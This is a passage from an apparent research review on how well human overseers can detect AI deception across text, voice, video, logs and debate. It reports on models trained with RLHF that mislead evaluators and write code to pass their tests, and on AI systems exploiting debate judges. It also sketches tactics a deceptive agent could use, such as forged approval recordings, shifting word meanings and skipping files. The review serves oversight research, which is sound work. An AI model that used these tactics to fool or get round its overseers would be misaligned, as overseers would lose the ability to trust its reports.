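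If the number of claims fell in proportion to the number of words, the AI would make roughly 21 claims instead of 37. It would then lose about 2 of its 14 points of persuasion, judging by the difference between the restricted and unrestricted AI. The extra persuasion that Wittenberg and colleagues found for video comes to 3 or 4 points on the same scale, if opinions vary as widely as they did in Velez and colleagues' survey. Slower delivery could therefore cancel much of the gain from a voice and face. A developer could avoid this loss by displaying a long written case while an avatar talks the overseer through it.

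### Trust and reliance over time

A voice may influence people more if they hear it every day than if they hear it once. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The engaging voice was more expressive, and its instructions also made what it said more emotionally responsive.

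People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Some of the extra time may just reflect how long speech takes.

The researchers also measured emotional dependence, which includes feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used voice were slightly less dependent than those who used text (regression coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one). Dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a five-point scale.

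This comparison holds time spent with the chatbot constant, so it leaves out any dependence that arose because the voices led people to spend more time with it. People who spent more time were more dependent, and the voices increased that time. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the worry that a voice makes people attached to an AI. The advantages of voice also shrank among heavy users, particularly with the neutral voice, which was linked to more compulsive use than text when people used the chatbot for a long time each day. However, people chose how long to talk, so the heavy users may have differed from the others at the start.

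Fang and colleagues did not test whether people believed false statements or followed bad advice. Their results are therefore better evidence of how attached an overseer might become to an AI than of how often that overseer would approve a bad request. Attachment could still matter if it made someone reluctant to correct the system or shut it down.

Some people fear a much stronger effect. They imagine that if people could talk for as long as they liked to an AI with a charismatic face, many would trust it more than any other source, even if they had been warned that it might lie and show them fake videos. In a milder version, people would talk to an AI companion for months, until it influenced their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would.

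There are good reasons to doubt that a stranger can easily talk people into acting against their own interests. Anyone who could be talked into this easily would have been at a disadvantage throughout human evolution, so people should have some resistance. Advertising and propaganda also have a mixed record, with no clear example of a technique that reliably changes important behaviour in large numbers of people.

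These doubts are weaker against the milder version, because friends and partners do influence people. A person has time to be close to only a few others, which limits how many they can persuade this way, but an AI system has no such limit. Velez and colleagues' experiment is somewhat reassuring. People's trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, but covert persuasion remained weak over the next eight and showed no clear sign of building up. Their chatbot was a general assistant, though, and a companion with a face might have more effect. People can also grow attached to a companion that only types, so a text restriction would not rule out the milder version.

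### How much a text restriction removes

Wittenberg and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much less an AI's case would persuade an overseer who read it than one who watched an avatar deliver it. The estimate assumes that text has an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, as the open conversation did in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Video might add the same fixed amount to this effect as it did for the political adverts and COVID-19 clips, or it might multiply the effect by the same factor, which was about 2.1 for the adverts and 1.8 for the clips.

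| How video works | Effect of text | Estimated effect with video | Share of the video effect that text removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed amount | 0.36 | 0.44 to 0.47 | 18% to 23% |
| Multiplies the effect of text | 0.36 | 0.64 to 0.77 | 44% to 53% |

On these figures, restricting the AI to text would remove between about a fifth and a half of its persuasive effect. It's unclear which assumption is closer to the truth. The effect of text was twice as large for the COVID-19 clips as for the adverts, while the extra effect of video was only about a third larger, which falls between the two assumptions. Both rows also rely on one-way videos of people. A live avatar could be more persuasive because it builds rapport, or less persuasive because speech is slow or its face puts people off.

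Restricting people to text would probably help most when an agent relies on delivery, such as an urgent tone or a hurt expression when the overseer hesitates. It would also help with a technical argument that the overseer needs to read twice. It would help much less against a long, fluent argument containing dozens of claims, because AI systems already persuade people this way in text. In Hackenburg and colleagues' typed conversations, limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies reduced its persuasive effect by about 30%, a reduction within the range estimated for removing the voice and face.

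## Recognising forged voices, faces and video

Audio and video can help people a great deal in judging whether a recording is genuine, though they do little to help people catch human liars. Lying only slightly changes a person's real voice and face. A forger has to create everything people see and hear, and each part may contain faults, such as flat intonation or lips that move out of time with the words. A transcript lacks these clues, so anyone can type a sentence that a politician never said and it will look just like a true quotation.

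### Real and fabricated speeches

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) measured this in five preregistered experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. The researchers began with 32 short speeches attributed to Joe Biden or Donald Trump, half of them real. For the other half, they wrote scripts, recorded professional actors reading them, and used software to match the lips in genuine footage to the new words.

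In the first experiment, 501 people saw the speeches in different formats and judged whether the politician had really said the words. They knew that half were fake and learned the right answer after each speech. Groh and colleagues later improved the video and replaced the actors with a speech synthesiser trained on the presidents' voices. They showed these forgeries and the real speeches to 1,006 people, who received no feedback and did not know how many speeches were fake.

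| Format | Accuracy, actors' voices | Accuracy, synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Sound alone | 81% | 65% |
| Sound with video | 85% to 86% | 74% |

Another 41,313 people found the first experiment online and took part without payment. They got 43% right with transcripts, which is worse than guessing, and 82% to 83% with sound and video.

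The readers scored poorly partly because of the experiment's design. Groh and colleagues balanced both the real and the fake speeches so that some matched the speaker's known political views and others contradicted them. A surprising opinion was therefore no sign of forgery. Readers might do better outside the experiment, where such opinions might help them spot a fake.

The table also suggests that sound and picture together can reveal more than the separate faults in each. If a judge favours neither verdict, d′ is 2 × z(accuracy), which gives 0.61 for the silent videos and 0.77 for the sound in the synthetic-voice experiment. If the two provided independent evidence, the best combined d′ would be √(0.61² + 0.77²) = 0.98, or 69% accuracy. People who had both scored 74%, so they may have used a cue that exists only when sound and picture are combined, such as a mismatch between the voice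 and the lips.

Better speech synthesis made the forgeries harder to detect. In a separate experiment, 302 people watched only videos with sound. They recognised 83% of the improved forgeries with actors' voices but 72% of those with synthetic voices.

Groh and colleagues also varied the share of fake speeches in the synthetic-voice experiment, setting it at either 20% or 80%. This had no significant effect on overall accuracy. But people who saw mostly fakes called speeches fake slightly less often, which made them 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones. They suggest that people do not expect fakes to be so common. An overseer who receives many forgeries may therefore not become more suspicious unless someone points out the forgeries.

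People also notice fewer forgeries when nobody has asked them to look for them. In the last experiment, 200 people simply wrote what came to mind after each speech.

| Format | Fakes that aroused suspicion | Real speeches that aroused suspicion | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% | 0.2 |
| Sound alone | 13.0% | 8.6% | 0.2 |
| Sound with video | 32.4% | 6% | 1.1 |

Video with sound had a clear advantage even here, although people did not suspect two-thirds of the forged videos. Sound alone was hardly better than a transcript.

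### Why other studies find lower accuracy

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, found a much smaller benefit. They asked 1,276 people to classify real and synthetic media in a survey that resembled a news feed. Accuracy was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for sound and 54.5% for sound with video. The best comparison uses 30 videos that appeared with sound in one survey and without it in another. Adding sound raised accuracy from 50.7% to 55.9%.

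*As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 62% for sound, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The ranking is uncertain because the margins of error are wide (38% to 83% for sound) and all include 50%. The averages also come from different experiments with different forgeries, so they are weaker evidence of a channel's effect than Groh and colleagues' comparison of the same speeches across channels.

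Familiarity probably accounts for some of the gap between the studies. Most Americans have heard Biden and Trump speak for years and can compare a recording with their memory of the voice, which they cannot do with a stranger's voice. Knowing the language helps too. Cooke and colleagues found that people were right 54.5% of the time when the speaker used a language they knew and 51.3% of the time when the language was foreign to them.

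The task also matters. Groh and colleagues' first participants concentrated on one question, knew that half the speeches were fake and could learn from their mistakes. Cooke and colleagues think the news-feed conditions in their survey made detection harder. Their participants recognised 64.6% of authentic items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content, which gives a d′ of just 0.09. Most of the gap between the two percentages reflects a readiness to accept items as real, much like the truth bias in lie detection.

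Adding a channel also helps people less when that channel is genuine. In Cooke and colleagues' survey, people recognised 49% of videos as synthetic when both picture and sound were synthetic, but 43.4% when the sound was authentic. Groh and colleagues tested the opposite combination by giving genuine footage an actor's voice. Their 206 participants were about 80% accurate with or without the picture. But the genuine picture made the voices more believable, as participants attributed the voice to an actor in 55% of the sound recordings and only 45% of the videos, when the true share was half in both.

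### Newer voices and video

Synthetic voices have become harder to recognise. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online listening game with 1,768 people and 138 speech systems, and compares the results with those of a similar game from 2021.

| Measure | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake recordings recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real recordings recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |
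| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the faults in synthetic speech as well as before but have become more suspicious of real speech. However, greater suspicion alone would have led listeners to catch more fakes, and they caught slightly fewer, so their ability to tell real speech from fake also fell. Listeners recognised voices from commercial services only 61.3% of the time, with a d′ of about 0.65. The two games used different recordings, which may explain some of the decline.

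A cloned voice can also pass for a particular person's. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners thought a clone and the real voice belonged to the same speaker about 80% of the time. Listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

Practice has mixed effects. Listeners in Müller and Choong's game, who got feedback after every answer, improved from 67% accuracy in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15 rounds. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but didn't make them better at telling AI voices from human ones.

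People can still sometimes recognise AI-generated video. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 people silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time (d′ = 0.66). In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found that 87 people were 60% accurate with clips from Veo 3 and two other systems. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers correctly labelled 60.3% of generated videos and 71.9% of real ones.

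Participants in Xue and colleagues' study had a fairly accurate sense of how often they were right, with an average confidence of 63.7%. But those who were overconfident in their individual judgements were more inclined to call videos human-made and more willing to share them. An overconfident overseer might pass on a forged recording without checking it.

The advantage of sound and video over transcripts therefore seems to be shrinking, at least for voices. In Groh and colleagues' work, sound's lead over transcripts fell from 24 points with actors to 7 with synthetic speech, and the lead of sound with video fell from about 29 to 16. The lack of feedback in the later experiment may explain part of this. The newer video studies did not compare video with transcripts, so they cannot show whether the advantage has shrunk. Repeating Groh and colleagues' experiment with forgeries from the latest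 systems would show how much of it remains.

### An AI that poses as a person

This advantage matters to an overseer when an AI pretends to be human. An agent trying to get access to a payment system might contact the overseer posing as a manager or a colleague from the finance team. If it can do this by text, it doesn't need a convincing voice or face.

AI systems can already pass as people in text. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants exchanged messages with a person and an AI for five minutes, then decided which was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who used slang, participants chose it over the person 73% of the time. Without that persona, they chose it 36% of the time. Participants were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried a trick such as telling the other party to ignore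 its instructions, so an overseer can test a suspicious correspondent through text alone.

Without such a test, people's suspicions can be wrong. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes online discussions in which people could not reliably tell whether an AI was taking part. In the discussions without an AI, 61% of participants thought there was one.

Speech has been harder for AI to imitate. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking with nine speech systems and played the conversations to listeners. The listeners judged the systems human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The systems came close to people in logic and in remembering what someone had said, but mechanical rhythm, misplaced stress and weak emotional expression revealed them as machines. Most of these cues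 would disappear in a transcript.

The typed and spoken tests are not directly comparable, because Jones and Bergen made people choose between a human and an AI, while Li and colleagues had listeners judge one speaker at a time and tested systems from 2025. But a later comparison had a similar result. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners judged synthetic voices more human-like than an actor's only 19% of the time on average. They liked one system's voices about as much as the actor's, which suggests that people can like a voice without finding it convincingly human.

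Live avatars seem easier still to recognise. Barrington and colleagues instructed avatars to present themselves as human in recorded video calls with 200 participants, who were not warned. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds that their partner was an AI, and only 1% said they never had. The question itself revealed this, so some people may have overestimated how quickly they knew. Participants most often mentioned unnatural movement, the tone and pattern of the voice, and facial expressions as clues.

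Software did not gain the same advantage from richer channels. The best text detector had error rates of 8% on one supplier's avatars and 23% on the other's. The best sound detector had error rates of 23% and 26%, and the video detectors also performed poorly. An AI's wording can therefore contain signs of its origin that people miss. Groh and colleagues' transcripts had no such signs because people had written the fabricated speeches.

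### Fabricated recordings as evidence

An AI can also present a forgery without hiding that it is an AI. Suppose the agent asks the overseer to release a payment and attaches a voice message in which the finance director appears to approve it. The overseer is more likely to catch the forgery by playing the recording than by reading a transcript.

Playing a recording can also make a forgery more convincing. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiment, people were more confident that an event had really happened after watching a video than after reading a transcript. That confidence is useful when the recording is genuine, but if a forgery has no noticeable faults, the overseer becomes more confident without being any more likely to detect it.

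Recognising the director's voice is not enough either, as Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Speaker, Not Human*. When someone disputes a recording in a criminal case, a forensic voice examiner compares it with a known sample and reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | same speaker) / P(evidence | different speakers)

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the speaker is the same. It does not show whether a person spoke at all, and a good clone should score highly because it sounds like the person it imitates.

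Malinka and colleagues asked a practising examiner to assess 20 Czech recordings and consider whether each might be synthetic. Four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. All four complete clones from an older tool scored below 1, and the examiner flagged them. But two of the four complete clones from ElevenLabs, a commercial service, scored 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner flagged neither. The examiner also missed three of four recordings in which ElevenLabs had generated just one sentence, which may be all a forger needs to change "don't pay" to "pay".

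In a separate listening task, this examiner accepted all 16 genuine Czech sentences but caught only 4 of 16 from the complete ElevenLabs clones. A second examiner caught all 16 cloned sentences but also rejected 11 of the genuine ones. The two used very different thresholds for rejecting a sentence, and both made errors that would be serious in court. Neither was highly certain when wrong, so their doubts were a useful warning. The study had only two examiners and four Czech speakers, which is too few to estimate how often such errors happen.

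Automatic detectors may help, but they can fail on unfamiliar forgeries. In Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), the forensic expert Hany Farid says that deepfakes now evade tools he created. The overseer may do better to ask the finance director, who could also say whether a genuine recording was misleading. It might concern a different payment or leave out a condition the director added a moment later, and examining the sound would not reveal either problem.

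### When the speaker is openly artificial

Participants in Groh and colleagues' study judged whether a politician had said certain words, not whether the words were true. Faults in the sound and picture helped them because the forged speeches had such faults and the real ones did not. An AI avatar's voice and face are synthetic whether it is lying or being honest, so signs that they are synthetic would not show which it is doing.

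In an invented example, an avatar's lips fall out of sync with its speech in 20% of its reports, whether it is lying or not. If 100 of 1,000 reports are lies, the lips slip in 20 lies and 180 honest reports. An overseer who rejects every report with a slip has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 20% each, so d′ is 0. The same rule would catch 20% of avatars with no false alarms if the overseer were instead trying to tell avatars from human callers, whose lips never slip.

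Better animation would remove the slips from both lies and honest reports, so the avatar would be harder to recognise as artificial, but its lies would be just as hard to detect as before.

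## Judging AI from what it says, and what can be checked

An overseer who ignores an avatar's face and voice can still check its statements against each other and against records it does not control, such as the log of the files it opened.

A log of an agent's actions gives people evidence about the agent's claims, because the log would look different if the claims were false, provided that the agent cannot edit it. An animated face adds only demeanour, which for an AI may look the same whether or not its claims are true. Experiments in which seeing a face barely helped people catch human liars tested demeanour, so they give no reason to withhold evidence such as logs.

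Even a few checks can reveal a lot. In an invented example, the agent leaves 15 of the 40 files unopened, and the overseer looks up some randomly chosen files in the log. The middle column of the table gives the chance of finding at least one skipped file, and the last column gives that chance if the agent skipped only one.

| Files looked up | 15 files unopened | 1 file unopened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 3% |
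| 3 | 77% | 8% |
| 5 | 92% | 13% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 25% |

An honest report always passes this test, so the overseer never raises a false alarm. But random checks rarely catch the problem when only one file is missing, and a log entry doesn't show that the agent examined the file carefully.

Text makes it easier to decide what to look up. An overseer can search a long report for every mention of a file, put two conflicting sentences side by side, and quote one back to the agent. An overseer could do the same with a transcript of a spoken report.

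Comparing an agent's statements with one another can't expose a consistent invented story, because only an outside fact can do that. Some facts are also hard to get from text. Someone has to run a program to find out whether it works, or look at a chart to see whether it supports its caption. A reader without the right expertise may not know which claim to check.

### Training a model to win approval

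In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can check a model's text after training has rewarded the model for winning approval. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that score well with a stand-in for human raters. People judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which.

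In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute could read only about a fifth of one in that time. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests.

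| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

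The training made the models more convincing but barely more correct. In the worst case, readers' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and readers noticed. After training, it argued for wrong answers more consistently and supported them with invented statistics or misleadingly chosen lines from the passage. Training had removed a cue that readers could find in the text, and it could remove vocal cues in a similar way.

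The programming model learned to write programs that pass the kind of check people make. Its training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, and in a pilot study people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model's faulty programs could pass every test the students wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely on those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained model's program failed the student's first test. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the faults they missed.

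Everyone in this study had evidence to check, either the passage or a program they could run. They were still misled when they had too little time to use it, or when the model had learned to pass their usual checks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

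### Plausible explanations

An explanation can also make a false claim more believable when the reader has nothing to check it against. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate how true 20 news headlines seemed, from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and people could change their rating. About half also saw an explanation for each label, written by the language model GPT-3. Participants learned only at the end that some labels were deceptive.

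A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the effect came from the label, but the explanation increased it considerably.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. But Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and honest explanations may have changed ratings less because they often agreed with what people already thought.

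People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation. But belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation's logic was faulty, meaning that it did not support the label. A careful reader can find that flaw in the text alone, but needs outside facts to spot a false premise in a valid argument.

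Researchers can get outside facts wrong too. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also covered trivia. It labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This mistake does not affect the results above, which come from headlines.

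Letting people look things up may not be enough for them to spot wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. One group also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to research the claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. They may have looked mainly for evidence that supported the answers, which is easy to find for parts of a wrong answer.

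In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that an AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before talking with it. This gave no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, which matter most to an overseer.

Longer conversations with the AI did not always lead to better judgments. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who consulted a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one turn with the model were less likely to be right, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. Still, the pattern suggests that people succeeded partly by answering what they already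 knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else. That strategy would stop working once the model could correctly answer everything they could.

### One pixel that cannot be a lie

Debate is meant to help with this by giving a second AI a reason to find which claim is worth checking. In Irving and colleagues' cat-or-dog game, only the two debaters see the photograph, and one of them lies about which animal it shows. They argue in text and can draw rectangles that the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the photograph per game.

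Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The honest debater draws a small, thin rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar cannot admit that, and replies that the green is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more of the picture, until the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the honest debater then reveals.

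A debater can lie about anything except the revealed pixel. The threat of revealing it is usually enough, because a debater who leaves a false claim about a colour unchallenged has in effect accepted it. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. They also pointed out that debate needs some fact that the judge can be shown. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

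A simpler version used AI debaters and an AI judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. Accuracy reached only 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit at the start, and so could change its answer later. A written record helps an overseer in a similar way, by preserving what the agent has claimed.

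A good opponent can reduce a large claim to one small check. For example, a debater says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. The opponent says which, and the debater has to divide that half again. After about 20 steps, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Similarly, if an agent skipped only file 31 out of forty, an opposing AI could tell the overseer to check that file.

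### Human judges of debates

Experiments with human judges often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier results as mixed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write the arguments for short debates about long texts. Judges without full access to the text were no more accurate after reading the debates. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a source text but hid it from the judge, and found that debate worked better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge but used language models as debaters, and debate helped again.

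In these experiments, the judge depended on what the debaters said about a text that only they could read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can bring that evidence back by quoting it, and the judge can rely on the quotation, as on the pixel, if software confirms that it comes from the text. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result.

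*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gave judges more information. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims, such as the claim that cloth masks block particles less well than surgical masks. The advisers and debaters were copies of GPT-4o that had relevant reference sources and cited them, and judges could question them in writing between turns.

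Carro and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, but gave the judges only the debaters' arguments. Each judge read one debate about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no hidden source. The table shows how often judges were right before and after reading the debate.

| Experiment | Debate, before | Debate, after | Single adviser, before | Single adviser, after |
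|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The counts that Rahman and colleagues give for the single adviser make it possible to separate discrimination from trust. Before the conversation, judges' answers matched the adviser's position half the time. Afterwards, they accepted it 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Discrimination, measured as d′ with a rejected falsehood as a hit and a rejected truth as a false alarm, rose from 0.58 to 0.67. The adviser had made people much more trusting but hardly any better at telling truth from falsehood. With debate, d′ rose from about 0.67 to 1.05, assuming judges leaned towards neither verdict. These values are higher than the average for detecting human lies partly because the judges already knew something about COVID-19.

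Debate also left people with a better sense of when they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the truth. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after talking with a single adviser.

The result of Carro and colleagues needs more caution. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people judged debates. They began well below 50% accuracy, so some of their gain could come from changing unlucky guesses. Including two other groups, who read debates before discussing them, brings the total to about 324 judges. Their accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 59%, which is hard to attribute to luck. Debate's advantage over a single adviser is less certain, because only about 80 people had a single adviser.

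Among judges who had read debates, keeping only the verdicts given with at least 85 out of 100 confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but left only 28% of the verdicts. Taking a vote among several judges also improved accuracy, but having judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve it further.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave inconsistent results. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also describe recent work that trains models through debate with AI judges. In one study, this reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developer wanted). In another, the models improved at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

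Debate may become less effective as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Engels and colleagues (2025) of four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given difference in strength, the overseer was most likely to succeed in debate, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

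### Ambiguous words and hidden flaws

Early trials in which people debated confusing physics questions exposed several ways for a liar to win. In free-form debates, liars avoided awkward questions by calling them ambiguous and changing the subject. A liar who spoke first could frame the problem wrongly, then support that framing with statements that were each true. The organisers responded by making both sides state their claims at the same time and object to specific ones.

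Ambiguous words still caused problems, because an agent could change what it meant by a word when challenged. Suppose an agent claims that it reviewed all forty files and that the files it reviewed contain no serious flaws. If the opponent challenges the number of files, the agent says "reviewed" means running an automatic scan, but if the opponent challenges the conclusion about flaws, the agent says it means reading every line. Each claim is defensible under one meaning, but no single meaning supports both. A debate that follows only one claim to the end may never reveal the change in meaning.

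Cross-examination is meant to counter this trick. The opponent questions an earlier copy of the agent, saved before the argument reached the disputed point, and quotes the answer to the judge. The copy has no information about which meaning will help the agent later. If it answers that "reviewed" means scanning, the opponent can attack the conclusion about flaws, and if it answers that the word means reading, the opponent can use the log to disprove the claim about forty files. If the agent now gives a different answer from its copy, the judge can see the contradiction. Developers can save and restore copies of an AI, but human debaters can only imitate this, for example by working in teams.

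Cross-examination doesn't help when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, a problem researchers call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may present a long calculation that leads to a false conclusion. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which step fails, so the judge must weigh a detailed argument against a vague objection. Carro and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal for reducing this problem.

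A judge can also make mistakes while checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore separates the chance that a check passes a false claim from the chance that the person carries out the check wrongly. In an invented example where these chances are 10% and 5%, a false claim survives one check at most 15% of the time, and three independent checks at most 0.15³, or about 0.3% of the time.

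But a judge's mistakes are often not independent. In Irving and Askell's informal debate on computer science, the judge stayed almost silent, misunderstood the question and chose the liar. More rounds would not have helped while the misunderstanding remained, because it affected how the judge read every argument. A typed question from the judge could have exposed it without audio or video.

### Pictures as evidence

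Some claims are easier to check with a picture. *Debate with Images*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studies AI systems that understand an image but give a misleading answer about it. Such a system might hide an important detail, exaggerate what it can see or invent something that isn't there. The paper introduces MM-DeceptionBench, a set of image-based tests for this behaviour.

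Its method has several AI agents examine the same case from opposing viewpoints and support their claims with specific visual evidence. This helps reveal misleading answers that a single AI judge may miss. The comparison is with an AI judge, so it doesn't measure how much the same evidence would help a person. The method also adds both opposing agents and a requirement to cite visual evidence, and either could account for some of the improvement.

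*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) also uses models as judges. Two AI systems that can see an image argue before a less expert language model, but only about questions on which they disagree. This saves effort, but if both systems make the same mistake, they never debate it.

An image contains more information than its description, and it lets an overseer check what an AI says about it. If an agent says that a warning light in a photograph is off, the overseer can look at the light. Showing a speaker's face is supposed to help for a different reason, which is that the face may reveal signs of lying. An avatar speaking the same sentence would give the overseer no more evidence about the light.

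Visual evidence can still mislead if it shows too little. In one case, an AI agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because that behaviour looked right in the flat video a human evaluator watched. A second camera angle would probably have exposed the mistake.

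## Designing what overseers see and hear

The designers of an oversight tool decide whether an overseer gets a second camera angle, a file log or a friendly voice. How much these choices can help depends partly on how rare deception is.

### When lies are rare

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 10 of them deceptive, and an overseer judges them as well as people judged human liars in Bond and DePaulo's review. The overseer would flag about 5 of the deceptive answers (48%) and about 383 of the honest ones (39%), so roughly one flag in 80 would be correct.

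If one answer in 100 is deceptive, investigating all 388 flagged answers would uncover about 5 lies, while investigating 388 answers chosen at random would uncover about 4. The company would therefore have had people read and judge all 1,000 answers to find about one more lie than it would by choosing at random.

The table shows what could change this. The third row is for the case where the overseer wrongly flags only 5% of honest answers. The last row is for the case where every answer is a report on forty files, and every deceptive report hides the fact that 15 of them were never opened.

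| Overseer | Lies flagged, out of 10 | Honest answers flagged, out of 990 | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge of human lies | 5 | 383 | 1 in 81 |
| Three points more accurate on both lies and truths | 5 | 353 | 1 in 71 |
| Average d′, but much more trusting | 1 | 50 | 1 in 64 |
| Looks up three files in the log for each report | 8 | 0 | All |

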